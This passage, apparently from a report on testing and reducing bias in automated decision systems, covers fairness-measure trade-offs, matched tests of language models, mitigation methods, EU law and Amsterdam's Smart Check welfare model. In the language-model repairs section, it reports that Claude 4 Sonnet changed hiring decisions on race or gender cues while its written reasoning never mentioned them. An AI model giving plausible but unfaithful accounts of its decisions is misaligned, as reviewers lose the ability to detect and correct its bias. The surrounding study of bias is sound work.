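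Chouldechova's data covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. According to the records, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years. If COMPAS had flagged the same share of reoffenders in each group and its flags had been equally reliable for both, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black reoffenders, which widened the gap.

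*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. It combines three requirements, which are calibration within groups, the same average score for true cases in both groups, and the same average score for everyone else. The proof can be followed with the numbers above. Calibrated scores add up to the number of true cases in each group. If x is the average score of people with correct claims and y is the average score of people with an error, then 500x + 500y = 500 for group A and 800x + 200y = 200 for group B. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so the system must never make a mistake, giving every correct claim a score of 0 and every claim with an error a score of 1.

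The three conditions can therefore all hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. When the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same, and many values of x and y satisfy them. The theorem does not depend on how anyone produces the scores, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risks without a computer.

### What the theorem leaves open

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the measures conflict and deliberately did not recommend how to resolve the conflict, but the consequences of a flag often give a good reason to prefer one measure. Suppose a court adds 12 months to the sentence of everyone the system flags. If the false positive rate is 40% in group A and 10% in group B, people in group A who would never have reoffended serve 3.6 months more on average than such people in group B. That is a strong reason to consider the false positive rate. In *The Possibility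 of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) describe the opposite case, a school that uses predictions to offer tutoring. There, a false positive gives a pupil an unnecessary lesson, but a false negative leaves a struggling pupil without help, so the false negative rate matters more. Amsterdam faced the same choice with its welfare model.

Some philosophers think that most of these measures are not requirements of fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, examines eleven of them and argues that only calibration could be a requirement. The argument relies on coin flips, illustrated here with simple numbers. People in two rooms each hold a coin, and a system that knows every coin's chance of landing heads predicts heads whenever that chance is above half. In one room, half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%. In the second room,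 the chances are 60% and 40%. The base rate is 50% in both rooms, and no system could predict better. Yet the false positive rate is 10% in the first room and 40% in the second. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness but are not unfair in themselves.

The example shows that a fair system can have unequal error rates. It is less helpful for real systems because their developers choose which data to collect, whereas nobody chose how predictable the coins would be. If a system has less data about one group, someone could perhaps have collected more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar view from Lazar and Stone, that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve its accuracy for that group without unreasonably worsening predictions for others.

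Calibration is also a fairly weak requirement. A lender could ignore income and give every applicant the average repayment rate of their district. If both ethnic groups repay equally often within each district, the score would be calibrated for both, but the lender would still turn down reliable people who live in poor districts. Calibration is worth requiring of any score that an official will read, but an auditor who finds it should still ask why the error rates differ. In the COMPAS data, among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, criminal record and the seriousness of the charge.

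The theorem concerns exact equality, which few auditors would insist on. Bell and colleagues found that if an auditor tolerates a small difference on each measure, many possible models satisfy all of them, even with moderately different base rates. With the COMPAS base rates, for instance, a tool could find 57% of Black and 63% of white reoffenders, with false positive rates of 34% and 28%, and about 64% and 59% of its flags would be correct. None of these gaps exceeds six points. But when base rates are far apart, a small tolerance helps much less. With base rates of 50% and 20%, the same error rates would make 63% of flags correct in one group and only 36% in the other. A provider can therefore calculate how serious the conflict is in its own case before building anything.

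Adding more measures cannot settle whether a system is fair either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that a system can pass any finite list of fairness measures and still fail another one, as long as the data for the two groups differ. A certificate of fairness therefore means only that a system passed the measures on a particular list, though the measure it fails may be one that nobody has a reason to care about.

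### Sample size and small groups

A measured gap can also be due to chance. Suppose a hiring tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women in a test with 100 people in each group. Even if the tool favoured neither sex, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time. The gap is therefore not statistically significant by the usual convention, which requires a probability below 5%. The data are compatible with anything from a 4-point advantage for women to a 24-point advantage for men. With 1,000 people in each group, the same rates would be highly significant, and the plausible range would narrow to between 6 and 14 points in men's favour. The impact ratio is 0.8 in both tests because it does not account for sample size.

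A test that finds no significant gap is only weak evidence that none exists. If the tool's true gap is 10 points, a test with 100 people per group will detect it only about three times in ten. Detecting it four times in five takes nearly 400 people per group. Before deployment, the tester may have only a small set of old cases or a short pilot. Comparing error rates takes even larger samples, because each rate uses only part of the data. In the benefits example, the false negative rate for group B is calculated from 200 of the 1,000 claims. Missing demographic data, a recurring problem in published hiring audits, shrinks the samples further.

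A system can look fair for each characteristic separately and still disadvantage people who combine two of them. Suppose a tool selects 60% of younger women and older men, but only 40% of older women and younger men. If the four groups are equally large, it selects 50% of men, women, younger people and older people. An auditor who checks only sex and age separately will find no disparity, although older women have an impact ratio of 0.67 compared with younger women.

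Testing every combination of characteristics quickly produces very small groups. Two sexes, six ethnic groups and three age bands make 36 combinations, so a test with 1,000 applicants has fewer than 28 people in each on average. Comparing each group with a reference group would also produce one or two false alarms by chance. Ferrara proposes replacing the single figure and fixed threshold with a test that adapts to the size of the group. It uses a standard significance test for large groups and, for small ones, Bayesian inference, which expresses the uncertainty left by the data as probabilities. It also calculates the smallest gap an audit could detect in a group of a given size. An audit report that included this figure would let readers see whether the audit found no bias against older women or included too few of them to tell.

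### Labels that record past decisions

Every error rate compares the system's output with a label, the record of what supposedly happened. In the benefits example, the inspectors knew which claims were correct. But the label often records only another decision, as with the hiring records used to train a CV tool.

Data on reoffending, for example, include arrests and convictions but not unsolved crimes. Chouldechova notes that US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes, according to the FBI statistics available at the time. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, even a careful comparison of error rates can be wrong.

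Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 400 who reoffend, and police catch 75% of the reoffenders in the first group and 50% in the second. The records would then show 300 reoffenders in the first group and 200 in the second. A system that predicted these records perfectly would pass an audit based on them, because its measured false positive and false negative rates would be zero in both groups. But it would copy the bias of the police, missing 100 actual reoffenders in the first group and 200 in the second. A system that identified all 800 actual reoffenders and nobody else would fail the same audit, because its false positive rate, measured against the records, would be 14% in the first group and 25% in the second.

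A larger sample does not help with this problem, since it only makes the wrong measurement more precise. The auditor needs evidence that does not depend on the old decisions. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes how Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data until the groups' base rates were equal. By the usual measures, the disparity then seemed to be gone, but a gap of about 10% remained when they measured it with data from audit studies. In an audit study, researchers send employers fictitious applications that are equally good but suggest applicants from different groups, so the researchers know in advance that the applications deserve the same answer.

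### Testing language models with matched documents

The same method suits language models, which often produce text that does not fit into an error table. A tester takes one CV, makes copies that differ only in a cue such as the applicant's name, and asks the model to rate or summarise each copy. Because the qualifications are identical, the tester does not need to know the base rates or who would have done well in the job. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so the tester has to repeat the test with many CVs and names, and over several runs.

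In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a looser version of this test on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They had the model play invented people of different races, gender identities or political views, with 20 people per group, and choose between two reasonable actions in the same everyday situation. They compared how often each group chose each action. They tried 804 combinations of an activity and a characteristic, and kept 506 cases with a significant difference. In 20 cases that offered a choice between a formal and an informal channel, such as a booking website or a text message, the model chose the formal one 40% of the time for Native American and Pacific Islander characters, compared with 57% for White, Black and Asian characters.

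These numbers do not mean that the model is biased in 63% of situations, because the researchers were searching for bias and could rewrite a situation up to three times if it showed none. With that many attempts, chance alone could have produced up to about 150 of the 506 cases. The test would also miss many smaller differences, because with 20 characters per group, a difference usually has to reach 20 or 30 points to count as significant. The characters also differed in background, personality and preferences, which the model had invented. The test therefore shows that the model's picture of a group affects its choices, but not that it would treat two identical applicants differently.

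Dialect is another useful cue, since people reveal it whenever they write. Earlier tests compared tweets in African American English with versions that crowdworkers had rewritten in standard English. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, found that the rewritten versions were also more formal, and that in over 10% of pairs the original contained more swear words. A model that reacted badly to the originals may partly have been reacting to the swearing. Harvey and colleagues instead generated prompts with the same meaning in several dialects and sent them to Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot. Rufus gave worse answers to prompts in minority dialects, and typing errors made the difference larger. The test requires only black-box access, so outsiders can run it without the company's help.

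Changing the cue also works for ordinary scoring software. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, replaces the features linked to a protected characteristic with those of the favoured group and scores each person again. On census data, the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest included 55% of the rejections that depended on those features. The result is limited because Barach identified those rejections by the same rescoring, and the data record incomes, not hiring decisions. But reviewers can use the method to find individual rejections to check, which they can't do with a group average.

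A matched test can miss much discrimination. If a model marks down career breaks, it will give the same low rating to two identical CVs with a five-year gap, one from Emma and one from James. More women than men have such gaps, so the model disadvantages women even though the test finds no difference. A name may also suggest age, class or religion, in which case the tester cannot be sure which trait affected the rating. The test also covers only the model's rating, while the outcome for the applicant depends on how a recruiter uses it. Matched tests therefore work best alongside selection rates from real applicants.

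### The four-fifths rule and the legal test

Auditors of hiring tools most often judge selection rates by the four-fifths rule, and many treat it as the law. Barach, for example, calls it the dominant legal test for adverse impact in the United States. Watkins and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, and that computer scientists have spread it by building the rule into fairness software under the name "disparate impact".

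In court, a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient to prove discrimination. Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to this four-fifths rule. The person suing must also choose a suitable population for comparison, and cases have failed because that population was too broad. Even a statistically significant gap does not decide the case, because the employer can try to show that the practice serves a business need. The outcome can also depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

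The rule and a significance test can disagree. If a tool selects 50% of men and 39% of women, with 100 people in each group, the impact ratio is 0.78 and the tool fails the rule, but the gap is not statistically significant. With 1,000 people in each group and rates of 50% and 42%, the ratio is 0.84 and the tool passes, though chance would almost never produce such a gap. When few people are selected, small differences in rates also change the ratio a lot. A one-point gap between rates of 2% and 1% fails the rule, while an 18-point gap between 98% and 80% passes.

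US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as part of their guidelines on employee selection, and never meant it to do what the software does. Under the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 2024 edition of the guidelines (EEOC, 2024), the agencies "generally" treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. The guidelines also discourage employers from avoiding the calculation, because the agencies may infer adverse impact from missing records if an employer has fewer people from a group than the local labour market would suggest.

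Watkins and colleagues accept that regulators with limited resources use the rule outside court. It makes sense for that purpose, because an agency that cannot investigate every employer needs a quick way to decide where to look. It also makes sense in an audit before deployment, as long as the auditor reports the sample size and a significance test with the ratio and does not present a pass as proof that the tool is lawful. The guidelines cover only race, sex and ethnic group, and they expressly exclude employers' duties under the laws on age and disability discrimination. A vendor that advertises a ratio above 0.8 for older applicants is therefore using a threshold from guidelines that do not cover age.

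## How bias is reduced, and how the repair is tested

When testing reveals a gap between groups that an organisation cannot justify, the organisation can drop the system or try to repair it. Such repairs, called bias mitigation, change the system's data, training or outputs to reduce a measured difference between groups.

Ferrara compares these three places to intervene. Changing the training data works with almost any type of model, but it can destroy patterns useful for prediction. Changing what the model optimises during training usually gives the best balance between accuracy and equality, but developers must build the change into a particular type of model. Changing the outputs requires no retraining, so it suits a customer who has bought a finished system, but it can make the results worse in other ways.

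### Reweighting the training data

Suppose a benefits office wants to train a model on 100 old records that show which claims its inspectors flagged. The inspectors flagged 20 of the 60 claims from group A (33%) and 24 of the 40 from group B (60%). The office believes this difference reflects the inspectors' habits and not the claims themselves, but a model trained on the records would reproduce it.

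Reweighting gives some training records more influence than others, so that group and outcome are no longer linked in the data. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give each record this weight:

w(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

Here a is the person's group and y is the outcome. P(a) is the share of records from that group, P(y) is the share with that outcome, and P(a, y) is the share with both. The numerator is the share that would have both if group and outcome were unrelated. A combination rarer than this gets a weight above 1, and a more common one gets a weight below 1.

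| | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Records after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, flagged | 0.60 × 0.44 = 0.264 | 0.20 | 1.32 | 26.4 |
| Group A, not flagged | 0.60 × 0.56 = 0.336 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 33.6 |
| Group B, flagged | 0.40 × 0.44 = 0.176 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 17.6 |
| Group B, not flagged | 0.40 × 0.56 = 0.224 | 0.16 | 1.40 | 22.4 |

After weighting, group A has 26.4 flags in 60 records and group B has 17.6 in 40. Both rates are 44%, the same as the overall rate in the original data. During training, a mistake on an unflagged claim from group B counts 1.4 times as much as before.

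Kamiran and Calders also describe a more drastic method, which changes the outcomes in the training data. In this example, the office would mark seven unflagged claims from group A as flagged and seven flagged claims from group B as unflagged, choosing the most borderline cases. In their experiments, this reduced discrimination with little loss of accuracy. But the office would be training a model on outcomes that never happened, which it might find hard to defend in court.

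Both methods assume that the two groups should have the same flag rate. If group B's claims contained more errors, the weights would train the model to miss some of them. The formula cannot detect this, so the office needs separate evidence, such as a random sample of claims that it inspects again without knowing the group. Balanced training data also do not guarantee balanced predictions, because the model may still learn differences from other features. Amsterdam chose reweighting for its welfare model.

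### Changing the training objective

Training is a search for the formula with the lowest loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. Developers can add a penalty for unequal treatment to it:

loss = error rate + λ × gap

The gap is the difference between the groups on the measure the developer has chosen, and λ (lambda) sets how much the gap matters. Suppose the search has narrowed to two formulas. The first is wrong in 20% of cases and has a gap of 15 percentage points. The second is wrong in 22% of cases and has a gap of 5 points. If λ is 0, the first formula has the lower loss, at 0.20 against 0.22. If λ is 0.5, the second has the lower loss, at 0.245 against 0.275.

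The two formulas tie when λ is 0.2. A developer who chooses that value is willing to accept one more error per hundred cases to narrow the gap by five points. This is a value judgement that an auditor with only black-box access would never see. The penalty also covers only the measure the developer chose. Fairness measures can conflict, so narrowing this gap may widen another.

### Separate thresholds for each group

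The simplest change to the outputs is to use a different threshold for each group. Suppose the office scores 1,000 claims from each group, and the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 40% of the claims with a score of 0.4 contain an error. With a single threshold of 0.5, the office flags 400 claims from group A and 600 from group B. It wants to flag 500 from each.

Group A has 100 claims that score 0.4, just below the threshold, and group B has 100 that score 0.6, just above it. The office starts flagging these group A claims and stops flagging these group B claims. Only 40 of the newly flagged claims contain an error, so the office is right about 40 of them, instead of the 60 it would have been right about by not flagging them. In group B it now misses 60 errors, so it is also right about 40 claims instead of 60. The 40 additional mistakes in 2,000 claims lower accuracy by two percentage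 points.

Going further would add mistakes faster. Flagging another 100 claims from group A with a score of 0.3 would add 40 mistakes, and 100 with a score of 0.2 would add 60. Kamiran and Calders describe the same pattern. Small corrections reduce accuracy only slightly because they change the least certain decisions, and each further change reduces it more as the corrections reach clearer cases. If a system outputs only yes or no, nobody can pick out the borderline cases, so accuracy falls in proportion to the size of the correction.

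Sixty people in group A whose claims were correct now face an investigation, while people in group B with higher scores do not. The only reason for the difference is the group they belong to, and this creates a legal problem.

A correction can also target individual decisions. Barach used the rescoring method described earlier to find decisions that depended on a protected characteristic, and then corrected them. The impact ratio rose considerably, but the groups did not reach parity, because features that count as merit, such as education, also correlate with group membership.

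### What a sound test contains

The office should set its bias measure and tolerance before the test, as under the draft EU bias standard. It should also decide in advance how much accuracy it is willing to lose.

The test needs unadjusted data that was not used in training. In the reweighting example, the weights were chosen to give both groups a flag rate of 44%, so testing the model on the weighted records would not show whether the repair worked. Kamiran and Calders always tested on separate, unmodified data.

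The office should also test groups that the repair did not target, because a correction for ethnicity could shift errors onto disabled people without anyone noticing. It should test combinations of groups too, since a repair might close the gap between men and women by raising only younger women's scores.

Testing the repair on data from a later period or another place shows whether it still works. The separate thresholds above produce equal flag rates only while the scores keep the same distribution. If a change in the rent rules pushes another 100 of group B's claims over its threshold next year, the office will flag 600 claims from group B and 500 from group A, even though nobody has changed the system. Ferrara recommends continuous monitoring for this kind of change.

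Comparing a system with the people who make the decisions now can change whether it should be used. If recruiters favour men by five percentage points and a repaired tool favours them by two, rejecting the tool leaves women worse off. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) provide such a comparison in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* They modelled their test on a field experiment in which 108 large US employers contacted applicants with typically White names 1.6 percentage points more often than equally qualified applicants with typically Black names. They gave fourteen language models about 24,000 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points, so it was probably no less biased than the employers. The comparison is rough because the models and the employers did not judge the same applications.

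The same experiment shows why a tester has to test again after every update. GPT-4o-mini, released a year later, favoured Black names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap. If an employer had corrected the first model by raising the callback rate for Black applicants by 2.1 points, and kept that correction after switching to GPT-4o-mini, it would have favoured Black applicants by about 2.7 points.

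### Repairs in language models

An employer that screens applicants with a commercial language model cannot reweight the model's training data or change its objective. The employer can change the instructions it gives the model, remove information from the CVs or choose another model. Most employers would probably try changing the instructions first because this costs almost nothing.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four instructions against discrimination, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles. In a simple test with only a CV and a basic task, the instructions almost eliminated the racial and gender gaps. The researchers then kept the same instructions but added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description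 of its culture from its careers page. Gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points appeared, favouring Black over White applicants and women over men.

The gaps were also hard to predict. Adding a description of Meta to the prompt produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in three leading models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer that tested its instruction with one prompt and then changed a sentence could not rely on the earlier result.

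Reading the models' reasoning does not help much in detecting bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. The model's written reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases. A human reviewer who saw a polite, plausible explanation for each rejection would have had no reason to object.

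Asking later models to be fair has had mixed results. *RupeeBias* (2026) tested nine of them, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on pay advice for fictitious workers in the Indian technology sector. The prompts varied one stated trait at a time, such as caste, religion, disability or whether the worker came from a city or a village. The researchers then added "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased" to the prompts that asked for a starting salary. This reduced the salary differences in most models. In the Indian model Sarvam 105B, the average difference between otherwise identical English prompts fell from 47% to 35%, which is still very large. The differences grew in GLM 5.1, both in English and in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English.

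These percentages include differences in either direction, so they reflect erratic answers as well as consistent favouritism. Sarvam 105B and DeepSeek V3.2 had the largest differences but were among the least consistent about which groups they favoured. An arbitrary low figure harms a person who asks for advice once as much as a prejudiced one does, but a correction that always adds something for one group would not fix the arbitrary one.

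For most models, the gaps in *RupeeBias* were largest between urban and rural origins, and the gaps by disability were often nearly as large. Tests that cover only race and gender would miss both. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or gender in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, but had an average difference of 28.5% in *RupeeBias*. The two tests measure different things, but the model's success in the first was a poor guide to its result in the second.

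Two other popular remedies are asking the model for reasons and assigning it a fair-minded role. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested asking for reasons and adding a statement about diversity and inclusion on models from 2023 and 2024. Neither reduced gender bias consistently. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. An employer that measured only the gap between men and women would have missed this drop.

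*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested the second remedy on five mostly older or smaller models. The researchers told each model that it was either an ordinary recruiter working under time pressure or a senior expert with formal training in ethics or fairness. The models then estimated salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions. In both roles, every model gave men higher estimates on average, by 1% to 3%. The male and female versions also differed in their stereotyped descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a smaller test with identical descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models in the ordinary role but in only one of four in the expert role. The expert role may therefore have weakened the response to the name, but the models still gave higher estimates for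 masculine wording.

The direction of the bias also depends on the task. Gerszberg and colleagues found that models were more likely to hire women but usually offered them less money. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested also favoured women for interviews, while Keita and colleagues found that men received higher salary estimates. An employer that uses one model both to select applicants and to suggest their pay therefore needs to test each task separately, because a correction that favours men in selection would not fix the lower pay suggested for women.

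Removing names from CVs, another obvious repair, also leaves plenty of clues to ethnicity and gender. In a test of 18 models on anonymised CVs from Singapore, *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that languages revealed ethnicity, while hobbies and activities revealed gender. CVs associated with Chinese and Caucasian men did better than those associated with Malay and Indian women. In languages with grammatical gender, the wording can also reveal gender, as *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) points out for German CVs written by language models.

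The most successful repair in these studies changes the model from the inside. A language model represents a text as long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Karvonen and Marks fed models short texts about people of different races and genders and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two averages gives a direction, u, along which the model represents the trait. They also calculated the midpoint between the two groups on that direction, b. When the model later reads a real CV, the repair changes each activation v to

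v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

The term v · u measures how far the activation lies along the direction. The change sets this value to the midpoint b for every applicant and leaves the rest of the activation the same, as if each applicant were halfway between the two groups.

With this repair, the gaps were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, even with the realistic prompts. It also worked when the only clue to race was an affiliation with a historically Black college. The researchers derived the directions from invented texts and tested them on real CVs, so the results are good evidence that the repair transfers to new material. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. But the experiment covered only Black and White applicants and men and women, so it does not show whether the repair works for other groups. The method also requires access to the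 model's internals, which customers of closed commercial models do not have.

### The law on sensitive data

Testing a repair, like any other bias test, requires data on which group each person belongs to. European law treats ethnic origin, religion, health and some other traits as special categories of personal data, which an organisation needs specific legal permission to use. Sex and age are not special categories, so tests for sex and age bias need only comply with the ordinary data protection rules.

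Until 2026, the AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use such data to counter bias, as Orrick notes. Article 4a, which the July 2026 amendments added, extends this permission to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI. For this wider group, the bias must be likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act leaves data protection law untouched except in Article 4a and one other article, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The extension does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

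An organisation may use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must pseudonymise the data, limit their reuse and control who has access. It may not pass them to anyone else, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It must record why it needed them. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities had asked that the use of such data remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, National Law Review reported.

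These safeguards protect people from the serious harm that misuse of their data could cause, but two of the safeguards make thorough testing harder. An organisation that deletes the data once it has corrected the bias may have to collect them again to test the next version. And because nobody outside the organisation is allowed access, an independent auditor might be unable to check the results against the original records, unless regulators treat an auditor working under the organisation's control as part of the organisation.

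Using group membership in a decision is riskier than using it in a test. Separate thresholds treat two people with the same score differently because of their group, which is direct discrimination. Since 1991, US law has forbidden employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests for people of different races, religions, sexes or national origins. In Europe, the Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that insurers could no longer charge women less than men. Kamiran and Calders cite this ruling as a case where the law requires equal treatment even though the data showed a real difference, since men had more traffic accidents. Some countries allow limited positive action for disadvantaged groups, so whether separate thresholds are lawful can depend on the place and the type of decision.

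For this reason, Kamiran and Calders designed reweighting to use group membership only during training, so the finished model doesn't require it as an input. This avoids the most obvious legal objection, but the developer has still used group membership to shape the model, and it is less clear how a court would view that. Separate thresholds for each group can equalize flag rates with less loss of accuracy because they use more information, so the law can rule out the technically most efficient method.

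Matched tests with invented applicants avoid the data problem because they involve no real people. The EU AI Act in effect favours them, since an organisation must show that synthetic data would not be enough before using real data. *PopResume* (2026) gives one reason synthetic data might not be enough, which is that changing the name or ethnic origin on an existing CV breaks the links between that trait and education, career and address that exist among real applicants. A provider that wants to know whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic group through those links has a good case for using real data.

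## Amsterdam's welfare model, from first test to live trial

Amsterdam put Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, through nearly every step described so far. The city began designing it in 2019, then tested it for bias, repaired it, tested it again and tried it on real applicants in 2023. This is the best documented case of careful testing before deployment, because the city opened its work to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which covered the story with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

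### What the city built

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to city figures reported by MIT Technology Review and republished by the Pulitzer Center. The city wanted its Smart Check model to take over the caseworker's first selection, hoping for fewer investigations, a higher share that found problems, and less bias. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the aim was more to keep people out of debt than to catch fraudsters, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

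The team chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that calculates a separate contribution for each feature and adds them up, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. Smart Check used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

The team trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had labelled more than half of these "investigation worthy", although in ordinary practice they flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

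The city also wrote impact assessments on data protection and human rights, and asked for outside opinions. Its data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients, persuaded the city to use fewer features and to leave out age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment and withdrew.

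### The first test

The city judged fairness by the false positive share, which is the proportion of all people in a group who are wrongly flagged. It considered needless investigation the main harm and wanted it to affect the same proportion of each group. It rejected the false discovery rate because that measures how efficient the flags are rather than the overall burden on a group.

In May 2022, the team ran the model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results by citizenship.

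| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch applicants |
| False positive share (the city's choice) | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch applicants |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch applicants |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch applicants |

The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant by the city's measure, and 70% more likely by the false positive rate. But flags against Dutch applicants were more often wrong, so the false discovery rate would have shown a bias against Dutch people. If the city had chosen that measure, it might have corrected the model in the opposite direction.

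The measures disagree because the base rates differed. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones in the data were worth investigating. This difference also exposes a weakness in the measure the city chose. If a repair brought the share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged to 15% in both groups, those flags would fall on a smaller pool of faultless applicants in the non-Dutch group. A non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would then have a 37% chance of being flagged, compared with 28% for a Dutch one. These non-Dutch applicants would have good reason to complain, even though the city's measure would show no bias.

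As well as showing a gap by citizenship, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city also ran the test on its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they replace people with software. The caseworkers were biased too, but in a different direction: they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Lighthouse Reports found that, overall, the original model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

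### The repair

The team responded by reweighting the training data to weaken the link between non-Western nationality and the label "investigation worthy". It corrected only for nationality.

On the test data, the repair made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal, but the smaller gap between men and women remained. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

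Some other gaps grew substantially, including the difference in false discovery rates and the gap between full-time parents and people without children, whom the model was already less likely to flag by mistake. Still, a correction can narrow several gaps at once even if it cannot close them all, and this one narrowed the gaps in both the false positive share and the false positive rate. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

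Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that a correction for migrants as a whole could leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postal codes. The city could have tested for bias against migrant women, but groups soon become too small to test as more characteristics are combined.

The city went ahead with the live trial. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, it stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and picked out applications better than staff did. The entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still makes both claims, without mentioning that the live trial contradicted them.

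### The live trial

The trial ran from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, although the planned dates in the register were April to July. The city put nearly 1,600 applications through the model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

Smart Check was supposed to reduce the number of investigations and better identify which applications deserved one, but it did neither. The number of investigations rose, and the applications it flagged were about as likely to deserve investigation as those flagged by caseworkers. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. In late November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the trial.

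The two main published accounts disagree about how the trial worked. MIT Technology Review's article reports that a human reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old selection process, so the city could no longer compare the two. According to the register, enforcement staff checked every application that the model flagged, while benefits staff handled the rest and could still refer one for investigation. This may explain the disagreement, since people saw all the applications but may not have made an independent first selection.

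If Lighthouse Reports is right, the finding that the model did no better than caseworkers is based on comparing the model's results on applications from the summer of 2023 with caseworkers' results from earlier periods, when the applicants may have been different. The city would also know less about the cases the model missed, because it would have found them only when staff happened to notice something.

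### Outsiders' tests on the city's data

Data protection law allowed the city to share its code and models, but not the records of individual applicants. Lighthouse Reports therefore wrote its own tests and sent them to city staff, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the reporters knew of no earlier case of such an arrangement. They received error tables for the training data, the first test and the live trial, with applicants grouped in eight ways, such as by sex or citizenship.

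The arrangement revealed that the model in the trial was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, which the city's own audit had not found. The city later confirmed that it had never looked at parenthood when it analysed bias. An outsider who chooses the questions can find such a gap without seeing applicants' names.

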